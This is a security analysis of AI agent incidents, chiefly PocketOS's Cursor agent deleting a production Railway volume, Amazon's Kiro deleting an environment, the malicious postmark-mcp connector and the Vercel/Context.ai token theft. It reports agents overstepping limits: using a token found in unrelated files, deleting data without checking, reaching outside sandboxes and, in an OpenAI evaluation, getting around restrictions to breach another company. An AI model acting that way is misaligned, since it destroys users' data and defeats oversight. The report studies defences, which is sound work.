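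When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Although news coverage treated this as a confession, the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question that invited an admission, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion and much weaker than the record of the request.

Cursor's controls could probably have stopped the call. Cursor's *Terminal*, as it stood shortly after the incident, describes a sandbox that runs the agent's commands by default and restricts their network access. Even if a user turns on network access, the default list of permitted sites does not include Railway. Cursor's *Agent Security* describes a different default, in which the user must approve every terminal command. Under either default, the agent should have needed someone's approval to make the call.

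Crane does not explain how the command got past Cursor's checks. PocketOS may have used the "Run Everything" mode, which skips them and which Cursor tells customers never to use. Someone may have put that type of command on a list of those allowed to run without restrictions, or approved the request without reading it closely. In each case, the protection would have depended on a choice made on a developer's computer.

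Neither default would have kept the agent from finding the token, because Cursor lets agents read files without approval. A setting that stops agents from deleting files automatically would presumably not have helped either, since the agent deleted nothing on the computer itself.

Cursor has since changed its default. According to Cursor, recent versions use a second model to screen commands that are not on the approved list and cannot run in the sandbox. This resembles Claude Code's automatic permission check. The feature's announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls it "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

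Crane and Railway disagree most directly about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and that customers could limit a project token to one environment. PocketOS's token had account-wide access, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

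A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion, but Crane needed the token to manage domains, which probably pointed to the production service. Railway limits where its workspace and project tokens work but not which operations they can perform, so even a project token might have been able to delete the production volume. Crane's demand for tokens limited by operation is therefore reasonable. Railway offered finer permissions through OAuth, but designed that route for outside applications acting on a user's behalf.

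Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, while its API deleted volumes at once, and this difference was known. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted through the API on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replies that such deletions are immediate and permanent, and points out that the documentation says so.

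Crane believed that Railway had stored the backups in the same volume they were supposed to protect. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer. Abdelwahab does not say in the post which copy Railway used for the recovery.

Other customers may not get the same recovery. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for help after deleting the contents of a database by mistake. According to a reply in the thread, Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. The customer then cited Abdelwahab's post about disaster backups and asked Railway to escalate the case.

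### Why the call looked normal

An identity check tests whether a credential is valid and whether it permits the requested operation. The token the agent used passed both tests. It came from Crane's account, so Railway had no reason to treat the request differently from one sent by Crane or by a routine script. Giving the agent a separate identity would not have blocked the call if that identity could also delete volumes.

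Little in the agent's request would have triggered a content filter, because it named a Railway volume to delete, as a legitimate request would. Neither account suggests that the agent had read a hidden instruction, so a prompt-injection filter had no attack to detect. DLP rules would not have applied, because no data left the company. An egress control could have blocked the connection to Railway, but a company whose agents deploy software there has to allow that connection.

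AgentCore's refund rule has the same problem, since it cannot distinguish a refund for a broken kettle from one for a working kettle. The request was wrong only because the agent's task concerned staging and the volume contained live data, and neither fact was in the request. A reviewer who knew both facts would probably have refused it.

This was approved-tool misuse, although PocketOS had approved the token for managing domains and never meant the agent to have it. In practice, an agent has the permissions of every credential it can find and use. A company that reviews only the tools it has deliberately connected will therefore underestimate the damage an agent can do.

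### The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

Two months before the PocketOS incident, the Financial Times reported a similar deletion inside AWS, in an article TechTarget dates to February 19, 2026. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that AWS engineers had let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild an environment, which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours.

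The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A senior employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejected this account the next day. It attributed the interruption to user error, a misconfigured role, and argued that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same thing. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and only in one region. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company also told The Decoder that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

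In its statement, Amazon calls the event brief without saying how long it lasted, and does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Several employees told the Financial Times that a second outage involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding tools, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false".

Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with Amazon's explanation of simple user error. But peer review is also a sensible response to a badly configured role, so the change does not settle who was right.

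A dispute over separate incidents at Amazon followed in March. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. CNBC reported that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one of them involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

### An agent failure or a permissions failure

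Both incidents can support Amazon's reading. A careless engineer or a faulty script with Crane's token could have deleted the same volume. The loss of another customer's volume on April 13 shows that Railway's immediate deletion was already dangerous, whatever sent the request. On this view, the remedy is ordinary access management, with narrower roles, a second person's approval, and a way to undo mistakes.

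A script or an employee with the same access could have caused the same deletion, but neither would have been likely to. A conventional script would normally have stopped with an error when it hit a credential mismatch. An employee assigned to a staging problem would be unlikely to search unrelated files for another token and then delete a volume without checking what was on it. The excessive permission at PocketOS had done no harm until an agent looked for a way to finish its task.

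In Anthropic's sandbox tests, Claude models often reached outside the sandbox for something useful, which suggests that this behaviour is not isolated. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports another deletion, in which a Claude Code agent removed 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has not published comparable error rates for agents and engineers.

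If the agent is the problem, the remedies are a more careful model, clearer instructions and a second model that checks each action. These reduce the number of bad requests but not the damage from one that gets through. Crane was already using explicit safety rules and a model Crane describes as Anthropic's flagship.

Treating the deletion as a permissions problem is therefore the better guide to prevention, because a token that cannot delete production data protects equally against an agent, a script and an engineer's mistake. The agent's behaviour affects how urgent it is to restrict such tokens. A company might have tolerated an over-powerful token in a forgotten file when only its staff could find it, but it should not do so once agents search the same files all day.

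### Limits that the resource enforces

A control at the resource, in this case Railway's storage service, applies to every request, whichever tool sends it. A developer cannot switch it off in Cursor's settings, and an agent cannot avoid it by finding another route to the same API.

Removing the delete action is the simplest such limit. An agent that fixes staging problems needs no access to production, so the company can give it a staging-only token. Railway now tells customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access. Since November, administrators have also been able to see and revoke every workspace token; before that, only a token's creator could, according to Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026). The announcement does not mention account-wide tokens like the one at PocketOS, so companies still have to find those themselves.

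Railway also recommends its MCP server, which gives agents a fixed set of tools and short-lived access to the projects a user selects. An agent that finds an old token on the computer can still call the API directly, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

Some agents need to delete things, such as unused test databases. Delayed deletion lets them request this while giving people time to object. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on May 1 that volumes deleted through the API could now be recovered for 48 hours, as in the dashboard. Railway also delayed the deletion of the volumes' backups. If these changes had been in place a week earlier, Crane could probably have reversed the deletion that afternoon.

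In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer asks Railway to remove a volume before its 48-hour window ends, and Railway's support bot answers that the window cannot be shortened. This also means that an agent cannot talk anyone into skipping the wait. Railway emails the owner a link for restoring the volume, but if the email arrives on a Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday, the 48 hours will have passed.

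A delay can also confuse whoever requested the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon kept repeating the delete command because the volume still appeared in the list. An agent could make the same mistake and then try a different method, so the API should clearly report that it has scheduled the deletion.

The 48-hour delay does not cover every way of losing data. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) had replaced a volume by accident and was told that the delay applies to deleted volumes, but apparently not to wiped ones. An agent with the database password could also empty the tables without deleting the volume.

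For actions that are hard to reverse, the resource can require approval before it carries them out. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email. Typing the name would stop a distracted person, but an agent could supply the name as easily as it supplied the token. The approval has to come through something the agent cannot use, such as a colleague's separate account. AWS's mandatory peer review follows this principle if the system blocks the change until the reviewer approves it.

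Requiring approval slows automated deployment systems, which create and delete resources many times a day. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API ran commands immediately because customers' scripts relied on that. A company could let commands run immediately in staging and require a second person's approval only for deleting production data, which should be rare.

A company has to set up separate backups before any damage occurs, and they cannot block a destructive command. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and that customers can restore a backup only to the same project and environment. Daily backups limit the loss to about a day's data only if they survive.

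Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes a stronger option that continuously copies database changes to a separate storage bucket. A customer can then restore the database to the moment before a mistake, including one that left the volume intact. But the bucket is also at Railway, so a customer should check whether a token that can delete the database can also delete the bucket. Keeping a copy at another provider, under credentials that no agent can read, avoids that problem.

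The company also has to know that the copy works. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends practising a full restore, because a backup nobody has restored is unverified. With a tested daily copy at another provider, PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of bookings, even if Railway had recovered nothing.

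## Postmark-mcp: an approved connector that changed

Unlike the PocketOS agent, which misused a working token, the agent in the postmark-mcp case did what its user asked. But the connector it used secretly copied the user's emails to an outside address.

Postmark delivers email for other companies' software. In September 2025, a developer copied the code of Postmark's official connector and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The copy let an agent send email through the user's Postmark account, and the early releases worked normally.

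### Ten days on npm

The developer published the first release on September 15 and the last, 1.0.18, on September 17, according to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*. Release 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to the same day as the last release, included a new line of code that added a hidden recipient to outgoing messages. The package was gone from npm by September 25. OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, published its entry on the package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on September 26.

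Software from the security company Koi flagged release 1.0.16 because it behaved differently from earlier releases, and Koi's researchers then found the added line. Koi asked the developer for an explanation, but the developer deleted the package without replying.

Koi says developers had learned to trust the tool over 15 clean versions, but by Snyk's dates they had only about two days to do so. A company that installed the connector on September 16 could have approved a clean release before the connector changed. Anyone who installed the latest release on or after September 18 got the hidden recipient from the start.

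The number of victims is uncertain. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that roughly 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were copied each day. Koi presents this as a guess, and it could easily be too high, because one company can download a package many times. Koi also says that the connector copied every email, but in the code that Snyk published, the hidden recipient was added only by the tool for ordinary messages, not by the one for template-based messages.

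Postmark said it was not involved with the package and had never published its connector on npm before the incident. It also said its own service was unaffected. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

Deleting a package from npm prevents new downloads but does not remove the copies already on users' computers. Those copies kept working and still added the hidden recipient to emails. A company that missed the news could have kept leaking email long after September 25, so the eight days between the malicious release and its withdrawal are a poor guide to how long any one company took to find out.

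### Why a one-time approval missed the change

Suppose a travel agency approved the connector on September 16, then updated it two days later. Its agent emails an itinerary to a client by calling the connector's email tool with the client's address, a subject and the text. The connector turns these into a message, adds the outside address (as it did from release 1.0.16 on), and sends the message to Postmark with the agency's access token. Postmark delivers it to both recipients, and the connector returns its usual confirmation to the agent.

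Everything the agency had approved was still the same, including the connector's name and its permission to send email, and the client received the itinerary. The version number shown to agents did not reveal the change either, because the code in release 1.0.18 still reported its version as 1.0.0.

Human approval of each email would have failed for the same reason. An employee who checked the agent's request would have seen the right client and the right text, because the connector added the other recipient afterwards. A policy engine such as AgentCore's, which checks the inputs to a tool call, would also have missed the added recipient. The connector's log recorded only the intended recipient and the subject.

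### Allowlists and version pinning

By default, employees can connect Claude Code to any MCP server, according to Anthropic, but an administrator can restrict them to an allowlist of approved connectors. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) announced a similar control for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in August 2026. Both products can identify a connector by its name, its web address or the exact command that starts it. Both companies warn that matching by name is not a security control, because users can give a connector any name.

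Matching by command is stricter because the command can include a version number. If the travel agency's allowlist permitted only release 1.0.15, Claude Code would refuse a command that specified 1.0.16. An entry without a version number would match only a command without one. That command runs whichever release npm supplies, so it could have started the malicious code. The administrator also has to lock the allowlist, since employees can otherwise add their own entries.

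Version pinning, which keeps software on one chosen release, would have protected an agency that had pinned 1.0.15. But an agency that first installed the connector on September 20 would probably have pinned 1.0.18 and kept the malicious code. Pinning the connector also doesn't pin the packages it depends on. Postmark-mcp depended on five and accepted newer releases of each, so a company would have needed to pin those separately.

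Waiting before installing new releases would have helped both early and late adopters. The malicious code was on npm for about eight days, so a two-week wait would have kept it out, but a three-day wait might not have. Waiting works because companies like Koi scan new releases without relying on them. It also delays urgent security fixes, so those need an exception.

A company could also compare each release with the previous one before installing it. Snyk found only one notable difference between 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, and a reviewer would probably have questioned an unfamiliar email address in the code. A change hidden in a large update would be much harder to spot.

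The easiest check was to see who had published the package. Postmark lists its official tools in its documentation, and postmark-mcp was not among them. An agency that approved only listed connectors would have rejected it on the first day. This check works against impostors but would not help if an attacker took over the official connector.

### Egress limits and DLP

The connector contacted only Postmark, as it had to in order to send email. Postmark's servers then delivered the original message to its recipient and the hidden copy to the attacker. An egress control that allowed traffic only to Postmark would therefore have let the copies out. Snyk advised users to block the attacker's domain on their networks, but for the same reason, that alone would not have stopped the copying.

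DLP rules on the agency's own mail system would have missed the copies too, because email sent through Postmark does not pass through that system. A DLP check on the agent's tool calls could have limited the loss, for example by keeping passport numbers out of emails. But the client was supposed to receive the itinerary, so a rule that allowed the agent to send it would also have allowed the copy.

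A prompt-injection filter would not have caught the attack, because it used ordinary malicious code and gave the model no hidden instructions. A sandbox could have blocked the connector from accessing the agency's other files, but the emails still had to pass through the connector.

### A fake database connector and a registry flaw in 2026

An egress control would have been more useful against an npm package that OSV listed in June 2026 (*MAL-2026-5481*, 2026). The package impersonated the official connector for Postgres, a widely used database, and sent details of the user's computer to an outside address as soon as it was installed. An egress control on the computer could have blocked that connection. An allowlist that Claude Code checks when it loads a connector would have come too late, because the harmful code ran during installation.

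Another problem in 2026 affected the official MCP Registry, a public list of connectors. The registry is supposed to check that publishers own the software they list. According to OSV, it skipped this check for one type of package when the service that stored the software was receiving too many requests, so a publisher could have listed software it did not control. Version 1.7.9 of the registry fixed the flaw, and there are no reported attacks that used it. Copilot Studio has the same weakness by default, because it allows a tool call when a security service times out.

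### Connectors that a vendor hosts

Postmark-mcp ran on the customer's own computer, so the customer could read its code, pin a release and restrict its network access. Other connectors run on a vendor's servers. The customer can see the names, descriptions, inputs and results of their tools, but not their code. The vendor can change that code at any time, and the customer cannot control where the server sends the data it receives.

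Freezing the list of tools doesn't stop a connector's behavior from changing after approval. According to a reply in the forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, ChatGPT locks the tool list when a developer submits it for review, but calls still go to the developer's live server. A tool described as "send an email" could therefore start copying messages without any change to its description.

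If the developer had hosted postmark-mcp, the change that added the hidden recipient could have reached every customer at once, including those who never install updates. Koi would have had no published releases to compare. But withdrawing the connector would have worked better, because shutting down the server would have stopped it for everyone.

The added risk depends on who hosts the connector. An unknown developer hosting it would expose messages to another company, but Postmark would not, because it already handles its customers' email. Even an honest host can have its access stolen, as happened with Vercel and Context.ai, or store data for longer than the customer expects, an issue in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI.

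### What platforms check after a change

OpenAI advises companies to treat a meaningful change to a connector's actions as a security matter and to keep new actions switched off until their owner has reviewed them. For example, an update might let a connector that could only read customer records edit them too.

OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes how company workspaces follow this advice, and its *Upload and submit your plugin* covers the public directory. Anthropic and Microsoft let vendors update some tools without resubmitting them. AWS's *Synchronize records from external sources* explains how a company's own catalogue of connectors picks up changes.

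| Platform | What happens when a hosted connector's tools change | Who or what approves the change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT company workspace | ChatGPT keeps the approved descriptions and inputs, and new actions stay off | An administrator, who receives no notification |
| OpenAI's public directory | OpenAI scans the connector daily and holds back changes it flags | Automated checks for eligible updates; new tools stay unavailable until approved |
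| Anthropic's directory | The vendor can add, change or remove tools without resubmitting the connector | Nobody in advance |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot agents with dynamic tool discovery | Copilot fetches the current tools in each session | Automated classifiers |
| AWS Agent Registry | Synchronising an approved entry creates a new draft, and the approved version stays listed | A reviewer, or nobody if automatic approval is on |

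These checks matter because an attacker could hide instructions in a tool's description, which a model reads before deciding whether to use the tool. The postmark-mcp attack required no change to the description, so comparing descriptions would not have detected it.

Platforms are also replacing some manual reviews with automated ones. Earlier in 2026, developers had to submit even small description changes to OpenAI for review, as jbrodriguez learned after editing one (*How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*). Microsoft says dynamic discovery cuts the time to release a new tool from days or weeks to almost nothing. The feature is starting with agents that Microsoft publishes. Administrators can see which agents use it but cannot turn it off without blocking the whole agent.

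Anthropic treats plugins, which are packages of files that can include connectors, more strictly than hosted connectors. It repeats its security scan whenever the developer changes a listed plugin's files, and keeps offering the last published version if the new one fails. A scan like this might have found postmark-mcp's extra line. For hosted connectors, Anthropic promises "both initial and ongoing reviews", but it told developers in its July 2026 guidance, *Manage your listing after publishing*, that there was no scheduled re-review.

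The initial review has limits too. According to Anthropic, most connectors enter the directory after an automatic scan, and reviewers test each tool only in connectors being considered for a "Verified" label. Postmark-mcp could have passed a test that only checked whether an email arrived. The official MCP Registry verifies the publisher's account or domain but leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm, and it tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

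Microsoft describes stricter rules for its own staff. Each connector has a named owner and a record of what it may do. The agent compares the tool descriptions with that record whenever it connects, and Microsoft blocks the call if they differ. Before approval, reviewers also check the connector's dependencies and the destinations it can contact. Parts of the programme, including automatic detection of unknown connectors, are still goals. The comparison of tool descriptions would also have missed postmark-mcp's change.

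A company can check for this kind of change without reading the connector's code. After each update, the travel agency could have its agent send an email to a test address, then compare the recipients in Postmark's delivery log with the one the agent requested. With release 1.0.16, the first test would have revealed the extra recipient. The same test works for a hosted email connector if the agency has its own access to the delivery log. However, it would not detect a host that copies the message on its own server before passing it to Postmark.

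## Vercel and Context.ai: how long stolen access goes unnoticed

On April 19, 2026, the cloud hosting company Vercel disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems and read some customers' settings. The attacker got in through Context.ai, a company whose AI agents could work in a user's other applications. A Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's product with a work account, and the attacker stole the resulting access token.

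The agents needed access to other applications to be useful, and that access still worked when someone else obtained it. Weeks passed before either company told the people affected. Neither company has suggested that an agent misbehaved or followed a hidden instruction.

### From one infected computer to customers' settings

Context.ai says in its *Security Update* (2026) that it released the product, AI Office Suite, in June 2025. The suite's agents helped users build documents and spreadsheets, and one feature let the agents act in outside applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee signed up with a company account and chose "Allow All" when asked for permissions. This created an OAuth grant to Vercel's Google Workspace, the company's email and document system.

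Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) traces the breach's probable origin to February 2026, when malware on a Context.ai employee's computer copied the employee's work credentials. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down both the environment and the product. It did not realise that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to the suite's users.

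According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used a stolen token to take over the Vercel employee's Google account, then used that account to get into the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved through internal systems until they could list and decrypt customers' environment variables. These are settings a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys for other services.

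| Date | Event | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Context.ai releases AI Office Suite | Context.ai |
| About February 2026 | Malware copies a Context.ai employee's credentials | Hudson Rock |
| March 2026 | An intruder takes OAuth tokens from Context.ai, which detects the intrusion but not the theft of the tokens | Context.ai |
| March 2026 | The attacker enters a Vercel employee's Google account | Trend Micro |
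| March to April 2026 | The attacker reads customers' environment variables | Trend Micro |
| April 10, 2026 | OpenAI warns a Vercel customer about a leaked key | One customer's public post |
| April 19, 2026 | Vercel discloses the breach, and Context.ai learns about the stolen tokens | Both companies |
| October 16, 2026 | Vercel finishes its remediation and closes the incident | Vercel |

The security company Trend Micro first dated the start of the breach to June 2024 and calculated a dwell time of 22 months. On April 21, in *The Vercel Breach* (2026), it corrected the start date to February 2026 and the dwell time to about two months.

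Even two months overstates Vercel's dwell time, because the count starts with the infection at Context.ai, before the attacker had reached Vercel, and ends with a public announcement, which may have come after Vercel discovered the intrusion. Vercel has published no date for the entry or the discovery. If the attacker entered the employee's account in March, between 19 and 49 days passed before the disclosure.

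Hudson Rock already had the stolen credentials in its database of malware victims for more than a month, and argues that revoking them immediately would have prevented the whole attack. That may be true, but Hudson Rock sells access to such data, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. A warning would also have helped only if it had reached Context.ai and someone there had acted on it.

Context.ai had a better chance to limit the damage in March. A company that finds an intruder in a system that stores tokens should assume the intruder has copied them. If Context.ai had warned every user of the suite then, Vercel could have removed the grant, perhaps before the attacker reached any customer's settings.

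The customer said that the leaked OpenAI key in the April 10 warning had never existed outside Vercel. If so, someone had exposed a stolen value nine days before the disclosure. Trend Micro notes that this is a single report and does not prove that Vercel knew about the breach at the time. It still recommends treating such warnings from providers as urgent, because they may arrive before the hosting company's own notice.

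Vercel kept finding compromised accounts after April 19. It first contacted a limited group of customers, then searched its logs more widely and found a small number of further accounts that the attacker had compromised. A customer that heard nothing on the first day therefore could not conclude that it was safe. The wider search also found some accounts with signs of a separate compromise, which TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'* attributes to malware or social engineering.

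### Why a valid token looks like normal use

When an employee signs in with a password, the company can require a second factor, such as a code from a phone, and check whether the device is familiar. With an OAuth grant, those checks happen when the employee signs in and approves the application. Afterwards, the application presents its token, and the service checks that the token is valid and covers the request. A thief who has stolen the token can also pass this check.

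Changing the employee's password may not help. Trend Micro notes that OAuth tokens work without the password and remain valid after it changes, and that companies rarely review them after the first approval. After the breach, Vercel advised its customers to switch on multi-factor authentication, which protects well against stolen passwords but would probably not have stopped an attacker who already held a working token.

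The log doesn't help much either. If an attacker uses a token from an office agent to open a sales plan, the entry shows a real employee's account, an application the employee approved and an operation the grant allows. Agents also make normal behaviour harder to define. A calendar application that suddenly reads contracts is suspicious, but an agent might search email on Monday and open forty contracts on Tuesday because its user asked for a summary.

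Attackers exploited the same weakness in 2025, when they stole OAuth tokens for Drift, a chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. They used these to query the Salesforce customer databases that companies had connected to Drift. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the requests went through Salesforce's normal interface and resembled those of legitimate integrations, so firewalls and security software on employees' computers were ineffective.

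Detection has to rely on less direct signs, such as the number of requests or the network they come from. Kutscher recommends systems that learn an organisation's usual patterns and flag bulk operations or odd use of an integration's token. A request from an unfamiliar network would be a useful warning, but an attacker who controls the vendor's servers can send requests from the usual address.

The attacker's speed might also have revealed the intrusion. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the attacker moved with "surprising velocity" and that he strongly suspected AI had helped. Trend Micro treats AI's involvement as an interpretation, since ordinary scripts are also fast. Either way, an account that starts reading settings from many unrelated projects within minutes is worth an alert, even if each request is valid.

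Preventing a broad grant is easier than detecting its misuse. Context.ai says that Vercel's Google Workspace configuration appears to have let the employee grant these broad permissions. Context.ai has an interest in saying so, but Vercel does not dispute it in its bulletin. Google gives administrators a page where they can manage third-party applications and search for those that have already accessed company accounts. An administrator who reviewed that list could have found Context.ai's application and removed it before the attack.

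Vercel was probably not the only company exposed. It warned that the compromise of Context.ai's application might affect hundreds of users across many organisations, and published the application's identifier so that other administrators could search for it.

### What the "sensitive" setting protected

Vercel lets customers mark an environment variable as sensitive. Once a sensitive value is saved, nobody can read it in the dashboard, but the customer's program can still use it. The attacker appears not to have obtained these values. In its first notice, Vercel described the exposed values as "non-sensitive", meaning that its systems could decrypt them into readable text.

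The name "non-sensitive" is misleading, because it covered every variable that nobody had marked as sensitive. That setting was off by default at the time of the breach, so a developer who saved a database password without turning it on created a non-sensitive variable. Vercel told customers to treat any unmarked keys, tokens and database credentials as potentially exposed, and to replace them first.

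Trend Micro describes the unmarked values as unencrypted in storage. But SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Rauch said Vercel encrypts all customer variables at rest, and Vercel's bulletin describes the attacker decrypting them. The difference mattered little to the affected customers, because encryption at rest protects data if the disk is stolen, but not if someone uses an internal system that decrypts it.

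One exposed environment variable can give a thief access to a much larger system. Trend Micro estimates that a typical project has 10 to 30 of these variables, so a company with 50 projects might keep 500 to 1,500 at Vercel. If one is the key to a shop's payment service, the thief could issue refunds directly, bypassing any limit set on the shop's agent platform.

Vercel has since announced stronger defaults, better safeguards and an overview of all a team's variables. Customers still need to check their older variables. Marking an existing password as sensitive keeps people from reading it in future, but doesn't protect against the use of a copy someone made in April, so the customer also has to replace the password.

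Vercel also publishes software packages that many websites depend on, and an attacker who altered one could have reached companies that had never stored a secret at Vercel. Vercel checked its packages with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, and found no sign of tampering.

### What 14 days and 67 days measure

Half of the intrusions Mandiant investigated went undiscovered for longer than the median dwell time of 14 days. The sample leaves out intrusions that nobody has found and many that companies handled themselves. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the rise in the median from 11 days largely to espionage groups and to North Korean workers who obtain remote IT jobs, both of whom try to stay hidden for long periods.

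Many victims learn about an intrusion from someone else. In 34% of Mandiant's cases an outside organisation told the victim, and in another 14% the attackers did, usually to demand money. A single incident can involve both internal and external discovery. Context.ai found its intruder itself but needed information from Vercel to learn about the tokens.

Organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, down from 81 days the year before, according to *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026). They contained only 13% of incidents within 30 days. The average doesn't measure how long they took to notice an incident. Ponemon includes outsiders who steal an employee's credentials, so an attack like the one on Vercel could count.

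Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. More than half involved careless employees, and only a fifth were caused by stolen credentials. The 67 days may therefore be a poor guide to stolen tokens in particular. DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk, sponsored the study.

The figures of 14 and 67 can't be added to give the length of a typical breach, because one is a median and the other is an average, which a few very long cases can raise. They also cover different organisations and kinds of incident, and neither separates out cases involving AI agents. They are most useful as a reason not to plan on discovering an incident within minutes.

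A warning also has to lead to action. OpenAI staff saw early signs in late May 2026 that agents under evaluation were getting around their restrictions, and received an alert on June 27, but did not stop the evaluation before the agents breached another company in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### How delay turns into exposed records

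Suppose a thief copies the token of a customer-service agent and starts reading customer records at 100 a minute. The log entry takes 5 minutes to reach the monitoring system, and the system takes another 15 to raise an alert. The security team needs 40 minutes to investigate and stop the agent. Nobody revokes the token, which works for another 60 minutes until it expires. The number of exposed records is:

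records exposed = rate of access × (log delay + alert delay + response time + remaining token life)

That gives 100 × (5 + 15 + 40 + 60), or 12,000 records. The table shows how the result changes with the company's controls and the time it takes to notice.

| Situation | Records a minute | Minutes | Records exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token works until it expires | 100 | 120 | 12,000 |
| The team revokes the token when it stops the agent | 100 | 60 | 6,000 |
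| The team revokes the token, and a cap limits reading | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| As above, but nobody notices for 14 days | 10 | 20,160 | About 200,000 |

Revoking the token halves the loss in this example because the remaining token life is half the total time. The cap then reduces the loss by a further 90%. It also works from the first minute, so it does not depend on a good alert. The service that holds the records has to enforce the cap, because a thief with a copied token can avoid a limit in the agent's own software.

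A cap can slow legitimate work. At 10 records a minute, an agent would take more than eight hours to retrieve the 5,000 records needed for a quarterly report. The company could use a separate agent for that report, with a higher limit and access to fewer fields, or have someone approve a temporary increase.

The last row is closer to what happened at Vercel. If discovery takes two weeks, it hardly matters that the token stays valid for another hour, and an attacker can take about 200,000 records even under a strict cap. Without the cap, the attacker could take about two million, or the whole database if it is smaller. A company that can respond within an hour still needs an alert to trigger that response.

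The formula also holds only if the first few minutes of reading are enough to trigger an alert. A patient thief could read two records a minute, which might look like an ordinary working day. A daily total for each token would help, because two records a minute adds up to 2,880 a day. None of these delays can be short enough to stop very fast actions. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, long before a log entry would have reached anyone.

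### When logs arrive and what they leave out

The 5 minutes in the example match the average delivery time for CloudTrail, AWS's service for recording activity in a customer's account. AWS does not guarantee this time, according to its *Working with CloudTrail log files*. If a customer has set up the log's storage incorrectly, CloudTrail retries delivery for 30 days, and the security team may have nothing to search in the meantime. Mandiant recommends an alert for when logs unexpectedly stop, mainly because intruders sometimes switch them off, but the alert would also catch this setup mistake.

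Microsoft's records can take much longer. Those for email, files and Teams typically become available 60 to 90 minutes after the event, according to Microsoft's documentation as quoted in michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data*. Microsoft does not guarantee this timing either. At 100 records a minute, a thief could read 6,000 to 9,000 records before the first entry appeared. With the other delays unchanged, the total number of records read would rise from 12,000 to between 17,500 and 20,500.

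Some controls can act before these logs are available. Defender, for example, can inspect a Copilot Studio agent's tool call before it runs. But that check does not cover a stolen token used outside Copilot Studio, so the audit log may be the company's main evidence.

Connecting a monitoring system after an attack has begun is also too late. Microsoft tells customers to expect a delay of about 24 hours before Entra data appears in a newly connected SIEM. Some reporting features start keeping data only after a customer upgrades to a paid plan, so the upgrade may not recover data from the days that matter most.

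Some events never reach the log, which is a larger problem. By default, CloudTrail records management events, such as changing an agent's role or creating a storage bucket. It does not record data events, which include opening a file inside the bucket, or network activity events (AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* lists the defaults). If a thief used an agent's credentials to read 12,000 files, the default log could contain no record of those reads, and the log delay in the formula would be infinite.

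CloudTrail's Insights feature, which reports unusual activity, is also off by default. It covers only management operations, so switching it on would not reveal the 12,000 reads.

Customers can turn on logging for data events, but it costs extra and the events often occur in high volumes, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. AWS lets customers log only selected operations, so a company could start with the buckets that hold customer records and anything else its agents can open.

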